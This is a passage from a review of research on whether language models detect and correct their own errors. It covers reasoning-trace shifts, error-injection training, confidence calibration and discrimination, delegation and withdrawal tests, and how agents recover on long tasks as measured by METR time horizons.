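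D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes before the first answer. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and collected more than a million traces at different stages of training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a car.

A passage counted as a shift only if it contained a phrase such as "wait" or "that's wrong" and GPT-4o judged that the model had really changed course. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators on 90% of 20 test cases. The annotators were told not to count minor arithmetic fixes, so the shifts are mostly changes of plan. The count would miss most corrections of small slips, which resemble the planted errors that models repair best.

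Shifts occurred in 6.3% of the traces. The table gives the results by model and task, including two models that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested but did not train.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
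| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

For the smallest model, the paper also gives overall accuracies of 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without. That comparison is misleading because more than 80% of this model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift. On crosswords, traces with shifts were more accurate, though the difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for clue difficulty.

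The mathematics results are more consistent, and d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are a symptom of unstable reasoning and generally harmful. The first claim is better supported than the second, because shifts may occur mostly in attempts that are already going wrong. In the earlier example of 100 attempts, those with a "wait" succeeded 50% of the time and the others 62.5% (60 of 96), even though backtracking saved two attempts that would otherwise have failed.

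Comparing attempts at the same problem removes part of this bias. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did this for the smallest model, its 18-point gap on MATH-500 shrank to about 8 points. But even on the same problem, the model is more likely to change course in attempts that have gone wrong. A fair test would compare attempts that had made the same error, only some of which changed course.

The models also had little room to recover from mistakes, because the mathematics prompt limited their output to 750 tokens. Qwen3-8B used an average of 5,755 on the same problems in Kang and colleagues' study. A model that started again after 500 tokens could run out of space. The limit may also explain why DeepSeek-R1 got only about half of the problems right, when it had solved 91.9% of them in Silver and colleagues' experiments. (R1's shift rate is about 5% in this study's tables but at most 0.25%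 in its text.) The study is therefore good evidence that small models with short traces rarely fix a failing solution by changing their approach, but much weaker evidence about models that can reason at length.

### Asking for a shift

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also prompted the models to reconsider. After a first attempt, they ran the same model again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose by 8.41 points. Their abstract links such gains to high uncertainty, but this figure covers all the samples, certain and uncertain alike. The numbers of answers that changed give these fix and break rates:

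| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model was no more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right one wrong. Its accuracy rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. It could have produced the same rates without noticing any errors, by discarding 46% of its answers at random and solving those questions again with a 50% chance of success. The second attempt may also have been better simply because the model had another 750 tokens and an instruction to think step by step.

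In the smallest model, a second attempt was more likely to succeed when the model was more uncertain. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Across three wordings of the instruction, the odds of a right answer on the second attempt were 2.2 to 2.5 times as high when entropy was one standard deviation higher, after controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was right. The relationship was not significant for Qwen2.5-7B, and it was reversed for Llama 3.1-8B. A rule of reconsidering when uncertain would therefore need testing on each model.

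### Teaching models with examples of correction

Kang and colleagues tested whether models get better at correcting themselves when trained on traces with more corrections, as they should if they learn self-correction by imitation. For each of about 6,000 problems, they collected two successful traces, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed right answers. They then trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on different mixtures of the two. After a wrong answer, Llama's next answer was right 5.3% of the time when all its training traces contained corrections and 5.0% when none did. For Qwen, the figures were 3.6% and 4.1%.

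Training on longer traces improved accuracy, mainly by improving the first answer. When Kang and colleagues trained models on traces cut off at the sixth answer instead of the first, accuracy rose by about 4 points, of which only 0.3 came from later reflections. They found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning, which raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection by 0.1 in one model with 7 billion parameters. Some of the 7.7 points might come from better error correction before the first answer, which this comparison cannot separate from better reasoning steps.

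Another approach is to plant errors in the training data and show the model how to correct them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, took the idea from self-driving cars, which learn to return to their lane after developers shift the camera's view. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. In 20% of the training solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The training taught the models to produce the announcement and the correction but not the error.

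The models learned to recognise planted errors but often missed natural ones, which Wu and colleagues collected from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions. In Sudoku, Qwen flagged a mistake after 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma did so after 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen recognised 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of planted ones. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points in every model. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points in two models and not at all in the third.

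The planted errors differed from natural ones in where they occurred, not in kind, because Wu and colleagues had copied the kinds of error the models made. When they generated 10,000 artificial errors for each of 100 places where a model had gone wrong in multiplication, the artificial errors included at least 95% of the model's actual ones. Planted errors fell at random, mostly on steps the model could do, so they were more like slips. Natural errors fell where the model tended to go wrong, so they were more like mistakes. The result also raises a doubt about Tsui's success in training a model on traces that contained corrections, because most of the improvement Tsui measured was on planted errors.

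Wu and colleagues think their result helps explain why reinforcement learning works better, since it trains a model on the errors it actually makes. SCoRe's success fits this view. But the models Wu and colleagues used were tiny by current standards, and larger ones might generalise better from artificial errors.

### Better steps or better repairs

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) describes a method for training a model in two stages. In the first, the model sees pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, and learns to prefer the right one. In the second, the model learns, after a wrong step has appeared, to prefer flagging and replacing it over carrying on. A variant of the second stage adds an explanation of the error, written by GPT-4o.

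Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the full method raised accuracy on MATH by an average of only 1.1 points, or 1.4 with explanations. The first stage, in which models learn to take better steps, raised it by 0.9 points on its own, and learning to repair bad steps added another 0.2 to 0.5. In one model, training on repairs without the first stage lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 53.1%.

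The researchers also compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained by different methods. After training with two earlier methods, the model flagged 50% and 55% of its wrong steps, compared with 33% for the new method, or 36% with explanations. But the earlier methods lowered its accuracy on MATH from 50.4% to below 49%, while the two versions of the new method raised it to 51.0% and 51.7%. The researchers suspect that the models trained with the earlier methods raised too many false alarms, but the training may also have made their reasoning worse in other ways.

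### Whether "wait" means that the model noticed something

A model's written "wait" is evidence that it has detected an error only if it writes the word more often after wrong steps than after right ones. The reasoning models in von Recum and colleagues' study met this condition, but they also expressed doubt in about 15% of sentences in undisturbed traces. Suppose five of 100 steps are wrong, and the model writes "wait" after three of these and after 14 of the 95 right steps. A step followed by "wait" then has an 18% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for steps in general, but 14 of the 17 doubts are false alarms or routine checks.

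Routine checks are useful because they can find errors that cause no unease. Allwood's students made such checks too. Writing "wait" may even prompt the check, since adding "Wait" after a planted error led many models to correct it. In such a case, the model has not yet noticed the error when it writes "wait", and writing the word leads the model to find it.

If spontaneous shifts were a response to doubt, they should be more common when the model is uncertain. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found this in crosswords, where an increase of one standard deviation in entropy about doubled the odds of a shift. In mathematics, the same increase reduced the odds by about 40%. However, average entropy over a whole trace is a crude measure of doubt about one step. A model can also correct an error without saying so, as some did in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so counting phrases will miss some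 detections and include some false ones.

What a model does after announcing a mistake is better evidence of self-correction than the announcement itself. When Wu and colleagues' models announced a mistake but failed to correct it, they almost always repeated the same wrong step. Such announcements can still be a sign that a model detected the error if they appear mostly after errors. But Wu and colleagues did not penalise needless announcements, so their recognition rates alone don't show whether this was the case.

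*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* includes an example that is easier to interpret. A custodian has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms, at 15 minutes each, and the model has to work out what percentage of his working time this takes. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model divides the total cleaning time by one day's working hours and gets 250%. It writes that the percentage cannot be more than 100 here, that there must be a mistake and that it will retrace its steps. It then repeats the calculation several times, getting 250% each time.

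That model gave a good reason for its doubt but could not find the faulty step. After the two-stage training, the same model again got 250% and at first identified the wrong step as the error, writing that it should not have multiplied by 100. It then took into account that the custodian had five days, divided 20 hours of cleaning by 40 hours of work, and answered 50%.

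## Whether models can tell when they are wrong

The phrases in a reasoning trace don't reliably show whether a model has detected an error. A more direct test is to compare the model's confidence in each answer with whether the answer is right. If models lack metacognition entirely, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold, they should be as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, unless shortcuts create a difference.

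### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers if it is higher for the right ones.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first gives every answer 70% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 wrong answers. The second gives each right answer 99% confidence and each wrong answer 90%. It is badly overconfident, but its confidence perfectly discriminates between right and wrong answers. If it revised only the answers with less than 95% confidence, it would revise all 30 wrong answers and none of the right ones.

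To correct itself, a model therefore needs confidence scores that separate its right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination) more than it needs scores that match its actual accuracy (calibration). *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about users, who will misread a badly calibrated score but can learn nothing from one that does not discriminate.

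A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.5 and the second scores 1. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, warn that this measure also depends on how well the agent does the task, because an agent that knows more has more information to base its confidence on.

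To correct for this, psychologists compare two quantities, d′ and meta-d′. The first measures how well the agent tells right options from wrong ones in the task. The second is the d′ that would produce the agent's confidence ratings if those ratings used all the information behind its answers. A meta-d′/d′ ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all of that information, and a ratio of 0 means that they use none.

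### Stated confidence

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could distinguish questions they answered correctly from ones they got wrong. In one of their methods, which Steyvers and Peters describe, the model answers a question and then labels its answer true or false. The researchers take the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence.

Steyvers and Peters report that a model's token probabilities consistently track its accuracy from question to question better than the confidence it states when asked. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence is mostly too high. Training with human feedback worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, possibly because the reward models used in such training tend to give higher scores to confident responses.

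Models lose some information when they state their confidence as a number. In one study that Liu and colleagues review, leading models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than 75% of the ratings fell on just three values. Their meta-d′/d′ was roughly 0.62 to 0.92, compared with 0.85 to 1.05 in another study that used the token probabilities of small open models. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but even the lower figures are well above zero.

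A model's stated confidence can also depend on the persona it adopts. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B answered questions as an expert or a layman, or as people of different races, genders and ages. Their stated confidence changed in line with stereotypes, although their accuracy stayed the same.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said yes and another said no, the one that said yes did worse about as often as it did better, after adjusting for differences in overall accuracy. A Claude model's judgments matched a Gemini model's performance about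 as well as they matched the Claude model's own.

A model could therefore be generally more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones without monitoring its own work, by recognising questions that language models tend to get wrong. A teacher can predict which exam questions students will find difficult without reading their answers.

But this experiment leaves out much of what self-correction involves. In the main version, the models judged each question before attempting it. On mathematics, reasoning models appeared to know more about themselves because they were trying to solve the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting reasonably set this result aside, since they were looking for an ability to assess one's capabilities without using them. But trying a problem again is a good way to check an answer.

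### Decisions that need a usable signal

A model can learn from human writing how confident people usually sound. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore adapts tests that psychologists use with animals, which cannot report their confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate does on some sample questions. The model then either answers each new question itself or hands it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score.

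Suppose the model is right 50% of the time and its teammate 70%. If the model hands over every question, the score is 70%. To beat that, the model has to pick out questions it has more than a 70% chance of getting right and answer those itself.

After Ackerman controlled for topic, length and other surface signs of difficulty, many models still delegated more often on questions they had got wrong in an earlier test, although the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman used the spread of the model's earlier token probabilities instead of whether its answer had been right. Ackerman also controlled for these models' estimates of how many college-educated people would know each answer, so general difficulty is unlikely to explain all of the result.

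The models nevertheless played the game poorly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever scored higher than either member would have alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Several models delegated more often when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at such questions.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a question it had answered before and told it, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong. The model had to give a different answer without seeing the first, so it needed to work out what it would have answered and avoid that. For comparison, Ackerman told the models only that their response had been lost and asked them to choose again.

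Many recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but at best about half as often as they should have. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on both sets of questions in a way that Ackerman could not explain by other strategies, such as choosing at random.

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In five of the six tasks, the models answered a question and then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer. Cacioli's main measure is

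P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

This measure is about zero for a model that withdraws answers regardless of whether they are right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 39 percentage points and GPT-5.4 averaged 28. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers in every task, although nearly all of them were right.

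Some of these averages depend on very few errors. In a task that included comparing the sizes of numbers, Sonnet 4.6 made two errors on 88 questions (97.7% correct). Its score of 93 points implies that it withdrew both errors and about 7% of its right answers. Without this task, its average would be about 26 points, still well above zero.

Cacioli also finds that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 "monitor" but "do not regulate". In the sixth task, a model could answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Both models answered 98.6% of the questions directly. But Sonnet's policy looks sensible, because under these rules answering directly is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet averaged 0.91 points per question, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which Cacioli credits with regulating because it took hints more often, averaged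 0.80.

Six misleading questions give better evidence that models fail to monitor their answers. Seventeen of the 20 models gave only wrong answers to these questions, kept every answer and bet that it was right. They seem to have had little warning that anything was wrong, much like people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem.

### People and models judging their own performance

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tasks, whereas Ackerman and Cacioli did not test people. In three of the five studies in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, participants estimated their total score both before and after the main task, so the researchers could see whether experience improved the estimate. Everyone practised with feedback first but received none during the main task.

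The three tasks were to identify 20 quick sketches, answer 22 obscure trivia questions, and answer 30 questions about an unnamed university. The trivia and university questions each had two options. Between 110 and 164 people took part in each study, and each chatbot did each task 30 or 100 times. The table shows the average distance between estimated and actual scores, for estimates made before and after the task.

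| Participants | Sketches (20) | Trivia (22) | University (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

People's error fell by 20% on the sketches. It fell by 12% on the university questions, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. It did not fall on the trivia. Haiku's error fell both times, by 17% and 9%. Sonnet's fell by a third on the trivia but rose on the university questions. ChatGPT and Gemini never improved and mostly got worse. Gemini identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, then estimated that it had identified 14.

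Cash and colleagues conclude that models, unlike people, largely fail to learn from experience, although they note that Haiku is an exception. Liu and colleagues describe this as a limitation not observed in humans. That overstates the difference between people and models, since people failed to improve on the trivia and Haiku improved every time.

Some of the improvement may not have come from learning, because anyone who starts with too high an estimate will usually do better by lowering it. People and Haiku lowered their average estimates after every task, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs. On the trivia, people's average estimate was about right at first, but they lowered it from 11.15 to 9.69, which is below the score they could expect from guessing. Sonnet's increase made its estimate more accurate on the trivia, where it had started too low, but less accurate on the university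 questions, where it had started nearly right.

However, a general shift cannot explain people's improvement on the sketches. People lowered their estimates by 0.23 on average, and if everyone had lowered theirs by that amount, the average error could have fallen by at most 0.23. It fell by 0.59, so people must have adjusted by different amounts, as one would expect if they drew on how the task had gone for them. They also gave less extreme estimates the second time, which may account for some of the gain. A general shift would be enough to explain every other improvement, including Haiku's and Sonnet's.

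The sketches are therefore the best evidence in these studies that people learned something about their own performance that the models did not. The gain was about half a sketch in 20. Cash and colleagues suggest that people could use cues from doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models lack these cues.

People had no clear advantage in discrimination. The studies also measured confidence in each answer, which gives these AUROCs, averaged over people or over a chatbot's runs:

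| Participants | Sketches | Trivia | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Gemini | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | 0.57 | 0.53 |

People could often tell which sketches they had recognised, but on the other tasks their confidence was barely more informative than chance. Gemini's sketches are a real case of discrimination without calibration. It greatly overestimated its score but tended to be more confident in its few right answers. (That AUROC leaves out 11 of its 30 runs, in which it got nothing right.)

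Steyvers and Peters point out that the comparison does not control for accuracy. Sonnet got 73% of the trivia questions right and people only 52%, so people had very little to base their confidence on. Sonnet may have had a higher AUROC only because it knew more.

Other research finds that difficulty and training affect confidence differently in people and models. People tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* finds that models' confidence is less sensitive to difficulty. According to Steyvers and Peters, training improves people's calibration, but there is no evidence that it improves their discrimination. Further training can improve both in models, although the gains in discrimination only partly carry over to other subjects.

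Cash and colleagues tested chatbot versions that were available free between late 2023 and March 2025, so newer models may adjust better. In research that Liu and colleagues review, GPT-5 was about as good as people at describing how it had weighed different factors in its decisions, but GPT-4o was not.

### Information inside the model

A model's activations may contain information about its errors that it does not express. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small program that estimates from the activations whether an answer is right. In a simple version,

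P(right) = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + c)))

where h is the list of activations, and the researchers set the weights w and the constant c using answers they have already marked. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information related to correctness. Yuan and colleagues' success in predicting faulty reasoning from internal states is evidence of this kind. Liu and colleagues describe a probe that improved a system's decisions about when to use tools.

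A successful probe does not show that the model itself uses the information the probe detects. The probe might also be picking up how difficult the question is rather than whether the answer is wrong, the same problem Moran and Whiting found with stated confidence.

Experiments in which models learn from a few examples to report on their own activations give better evidence that the models have some access to them. Liu and colleagues say that models with about 8 to 70 billion parameters often did this better than chance, and in some settings could also change their activations on request. But the models could report on or control only a small part of what the activations contain, and that part may not include signs of error.

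### From a signal to a correction

Liu and colleagues judge that language models are "not yet capable of robust metacognition", citing overconfidence, poor judgments of what models know and can do, and fragile introspection. They also report that leading models predict their own success better than chance, but that these predictions do not improve as the models become familiar with a task. Their judgment concerns how well models monitor themselves and is compatible with models having a weak ability to do so, as people are overconfident too.

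A model may not act on signs of whether it will succeed, even when they appear in its own writing. Moran and Whiting trained a simple program to predict whether a model would succeed, using only surface features of what the model wrote while assessing its confidence. On three of the six sets of questions, the program did better than the typical model's own yes-or-no judgment. The model had apparently produced useful information without using it, although it only had to give a different answer.

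Training may be part of the reason. Ackerman found that OpenAI's models were almost always too inclined to answer questions themselves, and some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate that had answered every sample question correctly. The signal may also change with the context. When models chose to answer a question in the Delegate Game, their answer differed from the one they had given in the earlier test nearly 30% of the time.

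A model's confidence is sometimes too weak a signal of error to justify changing its answers. Take a model with Sonnet's results on the trivia, 73% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.66, and suppose its confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. If it flagged its least confident answers until it had flagged 20% of the right ones, it would also have flagged about 40% of the wrong ones, or about 15 right and 11 wrong out of every 100 answers. Since each question has two options, switching all the flagged answers would lower its accuracy from 73% to about 69%. The model would do better to keep almost all its answers and use the flags to decide which ones to look up.

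These results refute the claim that models have no internal monitor, at least if a monitor is a signal that tracks errors and can affect what the model does. Ackerman's delegation results and Cacioli's withdrawal rates both show such a signal without relying on models' stated confidence. Critics who use "metacognition" to mean something more, such as conscious doubt, would need a different test.

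The claim that models monitor themselves less well than people do is harder to judge. The sketches give it some support, but the AUROCs give it little. Models may differ from people in how inconsistently they use the signals they have, since the same model can respond well to its errors in one task and ignore them in another. Researchers would need to test people on Ackerman's games and Cacioli's battery to learn whether people are more consistent.

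## Recovery in long tasks with tools and feedback

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which work in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a command line. A program carries out each action the model writes and adds the result to the text the model reads next. If the model writes faulty code, it can run the code, read the error message and try again. An agent has many more chances to go wrong than a model answering one question, but it also gets external feedback, as people do in most of their work. Long tasks are therefore a better test of recovery than exam questions are.

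### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a long task without feedback. Each model received a list that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of many common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so only its length made it hard.

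All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without a reasoning trace, even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, possibly because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of the models' own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history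 almost perfectly, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because a series of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another wrong total. A turn counted as right if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the later errors were new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

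Qwen3 models that wrote reasoning traces did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, their traces did not go back to those answers, so there is no sign that the models noticed the errors. The scoring would not have rewarded a repair either, because correcting an old total would have changed it by the wrong amount for that turn. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning models can stop one error from causing others, but not that they fix the first one.

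Asking the models to verify the previous total before adding the next number did not help much. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking used up the space available for text, and their accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, which requires only the latest total from earlier turns, but it would work poorly for programming, which depends on more than the last few edits.

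Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers leading models could add in a single answer while getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 left about one error uncorrected per 10,000 additions. We can't tell how much of this accuracy came from adding correctly the first time and how much from correcting mistakes in its reasoning trace.

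Errors also seem to compound in real tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that errors had led to further errors in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They caution that such judgments are subjective. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

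### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated how long skilled people need for each of 170 tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is how long those people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, and its 80% horizon is the same measure for tasks it completes in four out of five.

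*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that a time horizon reflects an agent's recovery from errors during a run. If an agent makes ten errors and repairs them all, METR records the same success as if it had made none. Rising horizons therefore show that fewer errors remain at the end, which could mean better first attempts, better repairs or both.

Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 31 failed runs of an early GPT-4 agent and 32 failed runs of a newer agent. The newer agent was much better at adapting to its mistakes, whereas the older one tended to repeat actions that had already failed. This is direct evidence of improved recovery, although it comes from a small, informal reading that left out successful runs. Agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information.

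Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. An agent could have this gap whether it repairs nearly all of its errors or none, so the gap doesn't establish that agents become unreliable because they can't recover from their errors.

Suppose that an agent goes off course at a constant rate and never gets back. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

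S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is then log 0.8/log 0.5 = 0.32 times as long. If the agent learned to catch nine-tenths of its errors immediately, both horizons would become ten times longer, and their ratio would stay at 0.32. The gap would change only if recovery affected long and short tasks differently.

The measured ratio is also fragile. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR first reported horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, METR reported about 55 and 20 minutes on its original set of tasks in March 2026, a ratio of 0.36. The estimate moved from below 0.32 to above it, presumably because METR changed its analysis.

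METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Time horizons are therefore least informative about how well the strongest models recover from errors on the longest tasks.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate and so has a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. He found that this model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter.

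Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The last inference is doubtful, because a constant failure rate is evidence only against late recovery. As the formal account showed, an agent that immediately catches a fixed share of its errors also has a constant failure rate.

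People's success declined more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed only about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, because 12 hours is eight half-lives. Ord mistakenly gave this figure as 6.25%, so the contrast is larger than he reported. He suggested that people might be better at correcting failed parts of a task, but noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

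In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k), in which k describes how the risk changes. If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. As Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. To see what this means, suppose that three agents all have a 50% horizon of one hour:

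| k | Success on a 7.5-minute task | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant risk) | 92% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (typical model) | 82% | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 73% | 22% |

On this reading, people do worse than a model with the same horizon on short tasks and better on long ones. That would support the critics, because it would be a sign that people recover from difficulties on long tasks.

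These curves can't show that the risk of failure falls within a task. Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 41% of two-hour tasks and 36.5% of three-hour tasks. It therefore seems to get through the second hour 82% of the time and the third 89% of the time. This rate rises, although the risk in any given task never changes, because almost all of the long tasks the agent completes are easy.

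Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, generalises this point and proposes using repeated runs to get around it. If the risk is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row on a task of length t is as likely as succeeding once on a task of length 4t, so the horizon for four successes should be four times shorter than the horizon for one. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter. Within Zhao's model, this implies that the risk rises during the task, the opposite of what Ord concluded.

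Zhao's own analysis found no convincing case of falling risk in any model. For all five of the strongest models in METR's first set of data, it pointed to rising risk. This is what we'd expect if errors breed errors, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. But it could also mean that an eight-hour task is more than eight times as hard for an agent as a one-hour task. The result also weakens with METR's newer data, and disappears for the strongest models there when Zhao uses only tasks that people were actually timed on. (Zhao worked alone, with AI assistants doing much of the mathematics, and the paper is a preprint. The step from four runs to a task of four times the length is easy to verify by hand.)

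Zhao cites a finding from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) that when agents attempted the same task repeatedly, 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, with the agent either always succeeding or always failing. About 60% would have been unanimous if the runs were independent. So an agent with a 50% horizon can do some tasks of that length and not others, rather than having an even chance at each. Many of its failures must then come from something it lacks or does wrong every time. This makes them closer to mistakes than to slips, and people are also bad at recovering from mistakes.

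Zhao suggests observing the same task at several lengths and inserting errors along the way. This would help distinguish the effects of differences between tasks, errors that cause further errors, and recovery.

### Starting from a failed attempt

Some benchmarks test recovery more directly by starting the agent in a situation where something has already gone wrong. In *Recovery-Bench*, the agent takes over after a failed attempt at a command-line task, with the changed files and a record of the earlier actions. Letta (2025), the company that created the benchmark, found that the best models on fresh tasks were not the best at recovery. GPT-5 was relatively weak on fresh tasks but ranked considerably higher in recovery.

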